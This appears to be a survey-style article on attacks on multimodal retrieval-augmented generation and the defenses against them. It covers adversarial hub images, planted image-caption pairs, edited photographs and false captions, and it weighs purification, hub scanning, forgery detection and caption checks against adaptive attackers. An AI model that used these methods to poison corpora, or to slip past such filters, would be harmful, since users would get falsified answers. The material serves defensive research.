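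In the test that matters most for images, which involved no attacker, accuracy with GuardRAG fell from 90 percent on ordinary clean passages to 72 percent when Jiao and colleagues added genuine passages that stated the same facts in different words. Accuracy fell because the filter removed 36 percent of the genuine passages. Photo collections are full of this kind of repetition. A dozen genuine pictures of one church may well form the large, tight and relevant group that the score singles out.

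Nobody appears to have tested either filter on images. The five-pair attack in *Poisoned-MRAG* would be a natural candidate, because its planted pairs all target the same question and probably lie close together. In the town archive, which has only one forgery, the forged front view could form a group of three with the genuine front view and the photograph taken from across the square. The filter would then remove the evidence along with the forgery. If the two front views counted as near-copies, the filter would keep the higher-ranked one. In the example, the genuine picture ranked higher, but only by 0.71 to 0.70.

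### Counting appearances

A hub can be detected by how often it is retrieved. Some hubs occur naturally, because in a space with hundreds of dimensions a few points always end up close to an unusual number of others. An attacker can make one that is retrieved far more often. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) used a gallery of 5,000 COCO photographs with 25,000 captions as queries. They changed the pixels of one photograph by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, using 100 of the captions to guide the changes. With ImageBind, an encoder for images, text and sound, the altered photograph ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub.

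One picture can outscore so many others because image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space, so even correct matches score low. A photograph and its own caption had an average similarity of 0.311, while the hub's average similarity to all the captions was 0.392. Hubs are less effective when the search starts from an image, because images lie closer to one another than to text. A hub came first for only 4 to 20 percent of those queries, depending on the encoder.

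Search engineers already had methods against natural hubs. Zhang and colleagues tested one called query-bank normalization, which keeps a bank of typical queries and lowers the score of any item that ranks first for queries in the bank and resembles many of them. They tried it on universal hubs and on hubs aimed at one concept, which targeted either captions containing a chosen word or captions with related meanings, such as those about outdoor adventures. The table shows the percentage of targeted queries for which each hub ranked first.

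| Planted hub | No defense | With query-bank normalization |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | 85.1 | 0.0 |
| Captions containing one word | 28.6 | 22.9 |
| Captions with related meanings | 100.0 | 95.3 |

The defense removed universal hubs from first place and slightly improved clean retrieval, with the share of relevant photographs ranked first rising from 48.4 to 49.9 percent. It barely affected hubs aimed at one concept, even though the attackers did not know about the defense, because a bank of typical queries contains few about any particular subject. The full version also needs a lot of computation, since every upload requires new calculations for the whole gallery. With a faster version, the universal hub appeared in the top ten for 45 percent of queries, compared with 12 percent for the full one.

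Another approach is to find the hub and take it out. Habler, Narajala and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Hubness Detector*, describe an open-source scanner that runs many probe queries against a corpus, records which items appear in the top k, and gives extra weight to high ranks and close matches. It then calculates how unusual each item's total is. In its simplest form, the score is

zᵢ = (hᵢ − median(h)) / MAD(h)

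where hᵢ is the number of appearances of item i. MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the counts from their own median. (Many programs multiply it by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation.)

Suppose the town archive has grown to 5,000 photographs and the operator runs 10,000 probes with k = 20. The probes return 200,000 results in total, an average of 40 per photograph. To keep the arithmetic short, the table treats seven photographs as the whole collection. The counts are invented.

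| Stored photograph | Appearances | z |
|---|---|---|
| Beach at sunset | 5 | −1.75 |
| Old post office from across the square | 25 | −0.75 |
| Forged front view, green door | 38 | −0.1 |
| Old post office, front view | 40 | 0 |
| New post office | 60 | 1 |
| Mail van | 90 | 2.5 |
| Planted hub | 2,500 | 123 |

The median is 40. The distances from it are 0, 2, 15, 20, 35, 50 and 2,460. The median of these distances, the MAD, is 20, so the hub's score is 2,460 / 20 = 123. An ordinary z-score would give the hub only about 2.4, because it uses the mean and the standard deviation, and the hub inflates both. The forged front view has a lower score than the genuine one.

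As a second measure, the scanner sorts the probes into clusters by meaning and calculates how evenly an item's appearances are spread across them, from 0 for a single cluster to 1 for an equal spread across all clusters. Universal hubs scored 0.92, and hubs aimed at one subject scored 0.06.

The scanner found nine of ten planted universal hubs when it flagged ten items for a person to review, an alert budget of 0.2 percent of the collection. Habler and colleagues got this result on two image collections of about 5,000 items each, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and COCO, both with CLIP embeddings. When the scanner flagged 20 items, it found all ten hubs. On FiQA, a collection of financial texts, it found all five hubs by flagging five items.

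These tests favored the scanner in two ways. Habler and colleagues optimized the hubs directly as vectors, without requiring that a real image could produce them. A real image, with limits on how far its pixels may change, would probably make a somewhat weaker hub, which would do less harm but also stand out less. The simulated attacker also knew nothing about the scanner, and the researchers leave adaptive attackers to future work. In a separate audit of a million genuine web passages, a review budget of 0.1 percent flagged 1,000 harmless passages, but all of them scored below 10, while planted hubs scored 13 to 17.

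Hubs aimed at one subject were again a problem. In a test with ten of them and 15 universal hubs, a scan of the whole collection listed none of the ten because the universal hubs filled the list. When Habler and colleagues restricted the probes to the targeted subject, the scanner found all ten. An operator who doesn't know the subject would have to scan for each possible subject in turn, which is feasible for the 101 kinds of dish in Food-101 but harder for a general archive.

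The choice of probes probably matters too. The scanner drew half of them from stored items and half from the centers of clusters of those items. In a photo archive, all of these probes would be image vectors, while visitors' typed questions would be text vectors. Image and text vectors lie apart, so a hub built for typed questions might stand out less in such a scan. The scanner also accepts real queries, so an operator with a log of past questions should use them as probes.

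### A single image aimed at one question

Scanning by subject works because each subject still has many queries. In Food-101, each kind of dish accounts for about 250 of the 25,000 queries on average, enough for a hub to stand out. If the attacker targets only one query, counting appearances can't single out the attacker's item, because every item in the top k for that query appears exactly once.

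A photograph edited to falsify one answer has no copies, forms no cluster of its own, and is retrieved about as often as the genuine picture it was made from. Jiao and colleagues write that, for text, the pattern may be too weak for their filter when only a few poisoned documents are retrieved. Habler and colleagues list attacks with few appearances among the limits of their filter. This gap is serious for images because a single poisoned image is often enough, as Liang and colleagues showed with single edited photographs. None of these filters would have had an obvious reason to remove those photographs.

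The filters still make large attacks more laborious. An operator who uses CLIP has good reason to scan for hubs, since one universal image can otherwise corrupt the results of thousands of searches. The need is smaller with ColPali or GME, because the universal page that Shereen and colleagues built never ranked first with either model. Without hubs, an attacker needs roughly a thousand images to falsify a thousand answers. Modern editing tools make that practical, and each image would look statistically normal. The uploads might still share an account or a date, but these filters use neither.

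## Cleaning images and detecting forged ones before indexing

An operator can also examine each upload individually before the encoder embeds it. Purification alters an image to remove hidden perturbations while keeping what it shows. The operator has to purify every image, because a perturbed one looks much like any other. Forgery detection rejects images with traces of editing, without altering any.

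Purification and forgery detection both come from image research, so they don't need to be adapted from text. But purification removes only signals that aren't part of what the picture shows, and a semantic edit changes what the picture shows without adding such a signal. In the town archive, the forged green door is as much a part of the picture as the gray wall around it, so a purifier that preserves the wall will preserve the door too.

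### Compression, resizing and blurring

The cheapest purifier is ordinary JPEG compression. JPEG cuts an image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from smooth gradients to fine checkerboards. It then rounds the strength c of each pattern to a multiple of a step size Δ:

ĉ = Δ · round(c / Δ)

People hardly notice the finest patterns, so these usually get the largest rounding steps. *I2V-DETACH* (2026) notes that rounding therefore does the most damage to perturbations concentrated in fine patterns.

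Suppose the rounding step is 20 and a pattern in the genuine photograph has a strength of 43, which JPEG rounds to 40. If a perturbation raises the strength to 47, JPEG still stores 40 and the change disappears. If the perturbation raises it to 51, JPEG stores 60, so a change of 8 becomes a change of 20. Compression therefore works best against attackers who did not expect it, because those who did can choose changes that cross the rounding boundaries.

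Resizing and blurring mix each pixel with its neighbors, so changes that alternate from one pixel to the next cancel out. Broad, smooth perturbations survive better. The mixing also degrades small print.

Shereen and colleagues left JPEG compression of their perturbed pages to future work. The closest evidence comes from agents, programs in which a vision-language model reads a screen or a photograph and acts. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) cite PRAC, an earlier attack on such agents. JPEG compression at quality 75 (out of 100) lowered PRAC's success rate against the model Qwen3-VL from 93.3 to 21.6 percent, but the rate rose to 53.3 percent when the attacker included the compression step in optimizing the perturbation.

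In Lin and colleagues' own tests, the protection from JPEG compression depended heavily on which compression levels the attacker had prepared for. They attacked 126 photographs containing text and changed each pixel value by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale, the same limit that Shereen and colleagues used. They prepared none of these perturbations for JPEG qualities below 60. The model's accuracy under attack was 60.1 percent when the defender compressed at quality 30, 66.9 percent at 20 and 76.7 percent at 10. Adding a perturbation prepared for qualities down to 10 lowered accuracy at quality 20 from 70.6 to 58.5 percent when the defender used a version of JPEG that gradient-based attacks can work through. The defender cannot compress much further, because quality 10 already leaves visible blocks in the picture.

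### Adding noise and rebuilding the image

A diffusion model is an image generator that developers train to turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Diffusion purification starts from the uploaded image instead of from pure noise. It first covers the image with some noise:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x is the image, with pixel values scaled to run from −1 to 1, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1. The number ᾱₜ falls from 1 toward 0 as the noise level t rises. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in what a natural picture would probably contain. It is unlikely to restore the perturbation, because natural pictures do not have one. DiffPure, published in 2022, is the best-known method of this kind.

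The noise level determines what the model can still recover. Once noise is added, a detail with contrast a stands out from it by a factor of a · √(ᾱₜ / (1 − ᾱₜ)). The square root equals 3 when ᾱₜ is 0.9 and 1 when ᾱₜ is 0.5. The table applies this to a photograph from the town archive, using invented contrasts for the lettering and the door.

| Detail | Contrast (0–255 scale) | Relative to noise, ᾱₜ = 0.9 | Relative to noise, ᾱₜ = 0.5 |
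|---|---|---|---|
| Small perturbation | 8 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Large perturbation | 32 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Faint lettering on a sign | 40 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Green door instead of red | 150 | 3.5 | 1.2 |

At the lower noise level, the small perturbation is five times weaker than the noise and mostly disappears, while the lettering has a fair chance of surviving. Hiding the large perturbation takes more noise, which also hides the lettering. The door remains visible at both noise levels, and its advantage is greater than the table shows because it covers thousands of pixels from which the model can work out the color.

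The large perturbation is a realistic case. *Poisoned-MRAG* used a perturbation limit of 32 for its clean-label images, and generation success on OVEN was 88 percent, compared with 64 percent at a limit of 8.

The same trade-off arises when photo owners perturb their pictures to stop anyone from training a model to recognize the people in them, though here cleaning works against the owner. *DP^2-VL* (2026) found that this protection partly survived JPEG compression, while diffusion purification weakened it more. The researchers suspect that strong purification also distorts the content.

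Large images are a practical problem because many purifiers first shrink them to the 256 × 256 pixels that their diffusion model accepts. GridPure, which *I2V-DETACH* describes, instead cuts a large image into tiles, purifies each one lightly several times and merges them. Lin and colleagues measured how this choice affects accuracy, using a purifier from *Divide and Conquer* (2025) that adds more noise to the regions that the protected model attends to. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the agent lost on unpoisoned inputs when answering questions about text in photographs and when picking a requested product from a web page showing five.

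| How the purifier ran | Text in photographs | Shop pages | Seconds per run, shop pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image shrunk to 256 × 256 | 35.7 | 16.5 | 0.29 |
| Full size in tiles, 200 steps | 11.4 | 3.0 | 45.57 |
| Full size in tiles, 4 steps | 4.0 | 3.0 | 1.05 |

Shrinking the image destroyed much of the text. With an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it lowered the score by 58.8 points. Corpora of page screenshots consist mostly of small text, so shrinking those images for purification should cause losses at least as large.

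The 4.0 in the last row understates the loss for a stored corpus. Purification is random, so each run gives a slightly different image, and Lin and colleagues got this figure by taking a vote over 20 cleaned versions. When they scored one version at a time, the same purifier lost 10.8 points, almost the same as the slow one. That larger loss is the relevant one for an archive that cleans each picture once and stores the result. On the shop pages, adding extra noise in selected regions gave no more protection than a fixed noise level that reduced clean accuracy by the same amount.

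### Purifying an entire corpus

*Poisoned-MRAG* tested purification at the scale of a real corpus by cleaning all 335,135 images in OVEN, along with the planted ones. The method first strips out fine detail with a linear transformation, then restores the content with a diffusion model.

Retrieval success fell by 0.65 and generation success by 0.66 for the clean-label pairs, whose images carry perturbations. Judging by the starting rates in the study's other defense tests, that leaves about 30 and 22 percent. When the researchers planted the same kind of pairs without any perturbation in a different experiment, retrieval success on OVEN was 31 percent and generation success 22 percent. The purifier therefore seems to have removed nearly all of the perturbation's effect. The remaining success came from the planted text and the ordinary resemblance between the pictures.

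The dirty-label pairs contain unaltered copies of the photographs in the questions, so the purifier had nothing to remove. Their retrieval success fell by 0.267, probably because a cleaned copy no longer exactly matches the photograph in the question. They still filled about 73 percent of the retrieved places, and generation success fell by only 0.04.

Purification lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.70 even without an attack. The difference is only six of 50 questions, but it agrees well with the loss that Lin and colleagues found for single cleaned versions of photographs with text. Users would lose about one correct answer in seven in exchange for protection against one kind of attack. Under the clean-label attack, accuracy after purification remained 0.20 below its original level.

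The run took about 23 hours on four 80 GB A100 graphics processors, or roughly one processor-second per image. That is practical for a museum's archive, but a crawl of 100 million images would take about 28,000 processor-hours at the same rate. Switching to a new purifier would mean processing the originals again.

### Encoders that tolerate damaged pages

Instead of cleaning the images, developers can train the encoder to ignore damage. *RobustVisRAG* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for document pages with blur, noise, poor light or shadows. Its encoder has an additional unit that gathers signs of damage from the whole page, and the units that represent the content cannot read from it. Chen, Liu and colleagues trained the encoder on clean and damaged copies of the same page, making the content vectors of the two copies more similar and keeping them unrelated to the vector for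 the damage.

The hardest test used pages that had been printed and photographed under poor conditions, with 1,891 pairs of questions and pages. Accuracy rose from 43.0 percent with the original system to 55.4 percent. Some of this gain came from additional training on damaged pages, since a comparison system with such training reached 48.3 percent. On clean pages, accuracy also rose from 50.4 to 58.2 percent.

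The name of the system could lead an operator to expect protection against poisoning, but Chen and colleagues did not test against an attacker. Natural damage has no connection with the question a user will ask. An attacker searches through all the small changes δ for the one that brings the image closest to a chosen question:

max sim(q, x + δ), with every pixel change in δ at most some limit

An encoder may perform well on average over a million blurred or dark pages and still have a weak spot that this search finds. The reverse also holds to some extent. Chen and colleagues tried a training method called FARE, which hardens an encoder against small worst-case perturbations. On the photographed pages, it raised the retrieval score only from 58.3 to 59.4, compared with 63.8 for their own system. (The score is the average of one divided by the rank of the first relevant page, times 100.)

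When an image-restoration program repaired the photographed pages before the search, retrieval fell from 56.5 to 53.6 and correct answers fell from 43.0 to 40.4 percent. Restoration can make a page look better to a person while removing something the encoder relied on, and purifiers could do the same.

### Attackers who expect purification

Diffusion purification works well against an attacker who does not know about it. On the shop pages, Lin and colleagues changed pixel values in the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64 on the 0–255 scale, which was noticeable but did not hide what the product was. They designed some of the perturbations to survive compression, resizing, noise and blur. With the four-step purifier, the agent chose correctly on 85.0 percent of the 60 pages. With JPEG compression, added noise or coarser colors, at settings that reduced accuracy on clean pages no more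 than the purifier did, it chose correctly on at most 40.0 percent. JPEG at quality 10 raised this to 68.3 percent but reduced accuracy on clean pages by 7.5 points instead of 3.0. This attacker knew the agent's model but not the purifier, and Lin and colleagues list resistance to attackers who know the purifier as a separate requirement.

Research on image classifiers gives reason to doubt how well purifiers work. The original paper on DiffPure, one such purifier, reported that a classifier recognized 70.64 percent of attacked pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny images in ten classes. A later evaluation found 45.83 percent, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

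Early tests made the purifier look stronger than it was because they missed perturbations that would have worked. To attack a purified classifier properly, an attacker has to calculate how each pixel affects the result through every denoising step, and the purifier's randomness changes that result from run to run. The early tests only approximated this calculation. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) reports that AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion methods for this reason. It uses a stricter test with 200 attack steps, each averaged over 20 random runs. *NADD* (2026), which introduces a newer purifier, also averages over 20 runs. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) describes purifiers as particularly susceptible once the attacker has accurate gradients.

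The lowest figure comes from a small experiment in *Keep It Real* (2025). The researchers started with 64 pictures that the classifier recognized after a diffusion purifier had processed them, then attacked through the entire defense. After 100 steps, the worst-case accuracy was 14.1 percent, or nine pictures. The paper notes that a randomized purifier sometimes causes errors on pictures the classifier otherwise gets right, so the attack may not have caused all 55 failures.

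That attack ran on two A100 processors for two days, which is about an hour and a half of processor time per picture. The defender needs only one second per image but has to clean the entire corpus, while an attacker with one target question needs a single picture.

These results may exaggerate the danger to a corpus. In most classifier tests, an attack succeeds if it causes any wrong label, but a poisoned image has to outrank the genuine pictures after cleaning, and in a page corpus it may also have to steer the answering model. The attacker must also guess which purifier the operator runs. *Poisoned-MRAG* did not adapt its perturbations to the purifier, and no one seems to have published a test that does so for an image corpus. For vision-language models in general, *CoDefend* (2025) describes compression and smoothing as often less effective against adaptive attacks. It trains its diffusion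 model on pairs of attacked and clean images, partly because standard DiffPure produces poor-quality images.

However, an attacker poisoning a corpus does not need to defeat the purifier. The dirty-label pairs passed through it without any preparation and achieved 92 percent generation success. The edited photographs in *Vis-Poison* would not need any preparation either.

### Detecting the edit itself

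Forgery detectors are an obvious defense against semantic edits because they look for evidence that someone changed the picture. A camera's sensor, color processing and compression leave faint, regular noise across an image. If someone pastes in an object from another photograph, its noise usually differs from the noise around it. TruFor, a detector that Fabrizio Guillaro and colleagues published in 2023, combines a learned fingerprint of this noise with the visible content. It marks regions that do not match the rest and gives the whole picture a score between 0 and 1.

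Liang and colleagues ran TruFor on 180 of their edited photographs at its default threshold of 0.5. It blocked seven of them (3.89 percent). The average score was 0.1087, so most of the forgeries were well below the threshold. The caption checker blocked 41 of the same photographs. Even if the two tools had caught entirely different ones, 132 of the 180 would still have entered the corpus.

Liang and colleagues do not explain the result, but it is probably due to their editing tool, the open image-editing model FLUX.2 [klein] 9B. Models of this type usually regenerate the whole picture, including the parts that look unchanged. The new door and the old wall then have the same artificial noise, so a detector that looks for a mismatch between regions finds none.

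A lower threshold would catch more forgeries, but Liang and colleagues give no figures for genuine photographs, either for this detector or for the caption checker. Pictures from the web are hard for any such detector because websites shrink and recompress uploads, which erases much of the noise it relies on.

TruFor is also older than the editing model it was tested against. A newer detector, trained on pictures from current editors, could look for traces of a generator across the whole image and might do much better. The 3.89 percent figure comes from one detector tested against one editor, so an operator should test a newer detector on fresh edits before ruling out forgery detection.

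Even a detector that recognized every edit would reject many honest pictures, because people brighten photographs, remove strangers from the background and let their phones sharpen faces, often with generative tools. Traces in the pixels do not show whether an edit changed an answer. The detector would also miss staged photographs, which can mislead without any editing. A signed record of where a file came from does not rely on pixel traces, but it cannot show whether the scene was staged either.

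An operator who wants both purification and detection has to run the detector on the uploaded file before purifying it. Diffusion purification replaces the camera's noise with a generator's, so genuine and forged photographs would carry the same traces after cleaning. Keeping the original files also lets the operator scan them again when a better detector appears.

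## Checking an image against its caption and the query

Purifiers and forgery detectors analyze only pixels. Many stored images also come with a caption, an article or other metadata, and an operator can check whether the image and the text belong together. The text must come from outside the system, because captions the system generates itself, as in caption-based retrieval, describe whatever the image shows, forged or not. Page screenshots usually have no separate text to compare.

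### A threshold on similarity

The simplest check embeds the image x and its text t with a shared encoder such as CLIP, computes the cosine similarity of the two vectors, and rejects the pair if

sim(x, t) < τ

The operator sets the threshold τ using clean pairs. The study of hubs found that even a photograph and its accurate caption score far below 1.

How well any threshold works depends on how much the scores of genuine and planted pairs overlap. Suppose that each kind of pair has scores on a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.04. The mean is 0.31 for genuine pairs, 0.19 for mismatched pairs, and 0.30 for genuine photographs with plausible but false captions. (All these figures are invented.) The two error rates for mismatched pairs are then

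genuine pairs rejected = Φ((τ − 0.31) / 0.04)

mismatched pairs accepted = 1 − Φ((τ − 0.19) / 0.04)

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean.

| Threshold τ | Genuine pairs rejected | Mismatched pairs accepted | Plausible false captions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 0.6% | 30.9% | 98.8% |
| 0.25 | 6.7% | 6.7% | 89.4% |
| 0.29 | 30.9% | 0.6% | 59.9% |

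Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. To lower both, the operator needs a score that separates the two groups better.

If the town archive holds 5,000 photographs and ten have mismatched captions, the middle row's threshold of 0.25 catches about nine of the ten but also rejects about 333 genuine photographs, which still means a lot of work. The check hardly works against plausible false captions, rejecting 10.6 percent of them compared with 6.7 percent of genuine ones.

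### Which poison should fail the check

The table sets out what to expect for four kinds of poison, and what the expectation rests on.

| Poison | Expected result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label pair | Often caught | Reasoning, plus tests on training data |
| Clean-label pair | Missed | Reasoning, plus one test on medical images |
| Edited photograph, honest caption | Missed | Reasoning from how little the edits move embeddings |
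| Genuine photograph, plausible false caption | Missed | Direct comparison of similarity scores |

Comparing an image with its caption is a natural way to catch dirty-label pairs, but the mismatch can be subtle. *Poisoned-MRAG* gives an example that pairs a photograph of the White House with a text about Buckingham Palace. Both are grand official residences, so an encoder may score the pair well above a photograph of a deer with a caption about a cat. Attackers usually want a believable wrong answer, which tends to be the same kind of thing as the right one.

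In a clean-label pair, the image matches its caption, so the check finds no mismatch. *Poisoned-MRAG* also alters the image's pixels, which could in principle lower its similarity to the text, but an attacker who knows the encoder can optimize the pixels to keep that similarity high. The operator should therefore run the check with a different encoder from the retriever's.

*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested an image-text similarity filter on collections of chest X-rays and tissue images. The researchers planted 40 image-text pairs, less than 1 percent of each corpus. Each planted image carried faint perturbations that made it more likely to be retrieved for questions the attacker had never seen, and each text contained a plausible misdiagnosis, such as pulmonary edema in place of viral pneumonia. The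 filter discarded pairs with low image-text similarity before retrieval, but the planted items still reached the top results about as often as without it. Filters that removed unusually dense or sparse clusters of images or texts did no better.

Yang and colleagues show this result only as a chart and don't report how many genuine pairs the filter discarded, so a stricter threshold might have worked better. Still, the result makes sense. A general-purpose encoder can detect that a report belongs with a chest X-ray, but the difference between two lung conditions probably changes the score very little.

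### Comparing two captions

A stronger version of the check has a vision-language model write a fresh caption t′ without seeing the stored one, then compares the two. Because both are text, a language model can also look for outright contradictions. But genuine captions often don't describe their pictures. The archive might have filed a photograph of the old post office under "Where the town's first telegram arrived", while a fresh caption might be "a stone building with a red door". A rule requiring close agreement would reject the genuine photograph.

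The best-developed score of this type is part of CASCADE, a detector from *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). CASCADE screens an encoder's training pairs, not a retrieval corpus, for backdoor attacks. In such an attack, someone adds a small visual trigger to some of the training images and replaces their captions with ones about a chosen target, such as bananas. The trained encoder then treats any picture with the trigger as a banana. Most of the poisoned pairs are dirty-label, meaning the caption doesn't match the image, so the study is the closest thing to a large test of checking images against their captions.

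CASCADE doesn't write the fresh caption out in words. A small network taken from a captioning program converts the image's vector directly into a text vector t′, and the detector computes

Δ = | sim(x, t′) − sim(x, t) |

The first term serves as a baseline for the particular image. Suppose a blurred photograph scores only 0.20 with its accurate caption. A fixed threshold of 0.25 would reject it, but if the generated text vector also scores only 0.22, Δ is just 0.02 and the pair looks normal. A sharp photograph with 0.34 for the generated text and 0.20 for the stored caption has a Δ of 0.14, which is suspicious. (These scores are invented too.)

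A second stage handles the uncertain cases. CASCADE takes the q pairs with the largest Δ, 100 by default, as examples of poison. For any other caption it calculates α, one minus the average similarity to the example captions, and does the same for each example against the rest. It then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that ranks a new item among known ones:

p = (1 + number of examples with αᵢ ≥ α) / (q + 1)

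A small p means that very few examples lie as far from the group as the new caption, so the caption is probably genuine. With a tolerance of 5 percent, CASCADE accepts a caption only if at most four of the 100 examples lie as far out. In theory, no more than 5 percent of poisoned pairs get through. That guarantee assumes that the examples and the remaining poison are interchangeable samples from one source. Chen and colleagues concede that using the most extreme pairs as examples doesn't strictly meet this assumption, though between 92 and 98 percent of the 100 examples were in fact poisoned.

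Researchers compared CASCADE with plain CLIP similarity on nine attacks against CC3M, a collection of about 3.3 million image-caption pairs from the web, with 0.5 percent of the pairs poisoned. With the threshold set to catch every poisoned pair, plain CLIP similarity also flagged 45.8 percent of the genuine pairs on average, while CASCADE flagged 5.8 percent. On the full collection, that would mean discarding about 1.5 million genuine pairs with plain similarity, or 190,000 with CASCADE, to remove 16,500 poisoned ones.

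Losing 190,000 pairs hardly affects training. An encoder trained on the pairs CASCADE kept classified 58.2 percent of a standard set of test images correctly, compared with 59.7 percent for one trained on clean data. The loss can matter more in a retrieval corpus, where a discarded pair may be the only one that answers a user's question.

Plain similarity was worst at separating poisoned pairs from genuine ones for the label-consistent attack, which aims to keep the picture and the label in agreement. It ranked a randomly chosen poisoned pair as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine pair 79 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. For seven of the other eight attacks, the figure was above 99 percent. This supports the expectation that clean-label poison is harder to detect, although the attack puts a backdoor in training data, which is different from planting an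 answer.

Chen and colleagues also tested CASCADE against attackers who knew the defense. They made the triggered images resemble the target's captions and, in two of three versions, varied the wording of the captions. To catch all the poison, CASCADE had to flag 8.8 to 11.4 percent of the genuine pairs. At its working settings, it missed some poison, and the backdoor succeeded 8.5 to 11.0 percent of the time, compared with an average of 0.12 percent for the original nine attacks. Without a defense, the adaptive attacks succeeded 79 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers suspect that the first stage remained effective because the captioning network represents images differently from the encoder that the attackers had optimized against. The attackers did not optimize against the captioning network, so an attack that did could succeed more often.

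Much of CASCADE's strength would not carry over to a corpus. Its second stage relies on the poisoned captions resembling one another because they all concern the same target. An attacker who targets a hundred different questions can plant captions that have nothing in common. With the first stage alone, the trained encoder's accuracy fell to 30.2 percent because so few genuine pairs remained, and one backdoor still worked 89 percent of the time. The designers set that stage to keep only pairs rated very likely to be genuine, so a looser setting would have preserved more accuracy but probably let through more poison.

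Chen and colleagues write that their method doesn't transfer directly to collections that keep growing or to detection while a model is in use. A corpus with captions in several languages might also need a newly trained captioning network. Detection added only 12 minutes to a training run, so the time it takes is not an obstacle.

### False captions on genuine photographs

MM-MEPA, the attack that Edemacu and Shokri describe in *Hidden in the Metadata*, leaves the photograph alone and plants one false caption per question. It targets systems that rank image-text pairs by a weighted sum:

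score = α · sim(q, x) + (1 − α) · sim(q, t)

Here α is the weight of the image, between 0 and 1. The attacker can't change the first term, so the planted caption has to raise the second while staying similar enough to the photograph to pass a consistency check. The study therefore tests the check against an attacker who expects it.

In one example, the model was asked what style of earrings the singer P. Susheela is wearing. It answered stud earrings, repeating the planted caption, even though it had been given visual evidence to the contrary.

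The tests covered 230 questions from MultimodalQA, with one result passed to the model, and 2,511 from WebQA, with two results passed. The table gives percentages. The fourth column shows figures for the two answering models, BLIP-2 then LLaVA, and the last column is for LLaVA.

| Collection and retriever | Right image retrieved before the attack | False caption retrieved | Attacker's answer given | Correct answers, before → after |
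|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultimodalQA, CLIP | 96.5 | 40.4 | 50.0 / 40.1 | 59.6 → 41.3 |
| MultimodalQA, FLAVA | 69.1 | 38.3 | 48.0 / 36.6 | 47.8 → 34.3 |
| MultimodalQA, OpenCLIP | 97.8 | 43.5 | 53.0 / 40.1 | 59.1 → 38.7 |
| MultimodalQA, SigLIP | 15.2 | 86.5 | 91.6 / 73.3 | 37.8 → 11.3 |
| WebQA, CLIP | 66.1 | 89.1 | 64.5 / 52.4 | 38.3 → 7.9 |
| WebQA, FLAVA | 68.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 / 51.6 | 39.1 → 7.9 |
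| WebQA, OpenCLIP | 78.5 | 94.1 | 66.7 / 54.7 | 39.4 → 6.3 |
| WebQA, SigLIP | 15.7 | 11.4 | 25.4 / 24.2 | 34.0 → 29.5 |

The study's headline success rates, over 91 percent on MultimodalQA and over 66 percent on WebQA, are the highest of eight combinations on each collection. The 91.6 percent comes from SigLIP, which found the right image for only 15.2 percent of the questions before the attack. An operator would be unlikely to keep such an inaccurate retriever. With the other three retrievers, the rate on MultimodalQA ranged from 37 to 53 percent.

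Even those rates include accidental matches, so the drop in accuracy is firmer evidence. On WebQA, with the three working retrievers, LLaVA's accuracy fell from 38 or 39 percent to between 6 and 8 percent, although the two retrieved results still included a genuine entry for 53 to 65 percent of the questions. Both answering models date from 2023, and current models may rely less on a caption when they also have the image.

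To test the consistency check, Edemacu and Shokri compared each photograph's similarity to its true caption with its similarity to the false one. The two sets of scores largely overlapped for all four retrievers on both collections, with nearly the same averages. Any threshold would therefore reject similar shares of true and false captions, though the study only plots the scores and gives no error rates. This finding doesn't depend on the answering models, so their age doesn't weaken it.

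True and false captions for the same photograph usually share the subject and setting and differ in one detail. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that CLIP represents objects more reliably than other aspects of a scene, such as how things are combined. CLIP may therefore miss the error in a caption that correctly mentions a singer and earrings but describes the wrong earrings.

The genuine photograph also seems to help the attacker. When *MM-PoisonRAG* put planted text beside a blank image, the retriever never returned it.

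A fresh caption would help only if it mentioned the earrings. A more promising check would ask a vision-language model a question about the picture for each claim in the stored caption, such as what kind of earrings the woman is wearing. The operator could do this once, at indexing time, because the false caption contains the detail to check. Edemacu and Shokri suggest something similar, matching the text to particular regions of the image, but they did not test it. This kind of check would fail for claims that a picture can't settle, such as the year a building opened.

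Checking an image against its caption or the query requires examining the pixels. *Trust Before Fusion*, a 2026 study of unreliable evidence in multimodal RAG, includes false captions on unchanged images among its seven kinds of image pollution. But the components it uses to select which evidence to rely on process only text and metadata, so they cannot detect that a caption contradicts its image.

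### Details that matter only once someone asks

An edited photograph can still match its caption, so comparing the two doesn't reveal the edit. For example, "Old post office, front view" accurately describes both the genuine picture and a forgery in which the door has been changed to green. To catch the forgery, a check at indexing time would have to examine the door without knowing that anyone will ask about it.

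This gap explains the rooster example from Liang and colleagues. Their captioning instructions asked for a concise summary suited to retrieval, which is unlikely to mention a rooster's toes. Other questions in the study are just as narrow. One asks whether an 1849 coin has an odd or even number of stars, and another asks about the color of the downspouts on a pub in Chester.

The rooster example illustrates the idea but is weak evidence for it, because it uses one photograph and one small model, Qwen3-VL-4B. The comparison of 180 pairs of original and edited photographs is stronger evidence, because the captions of the two versions were usually similar. The captions differed more in 21 pairs, which suggests that some edits show up in a description. For example, if an edit replaces the book in Rembrandt's hand with a sword, a captioner may well mention the sword.

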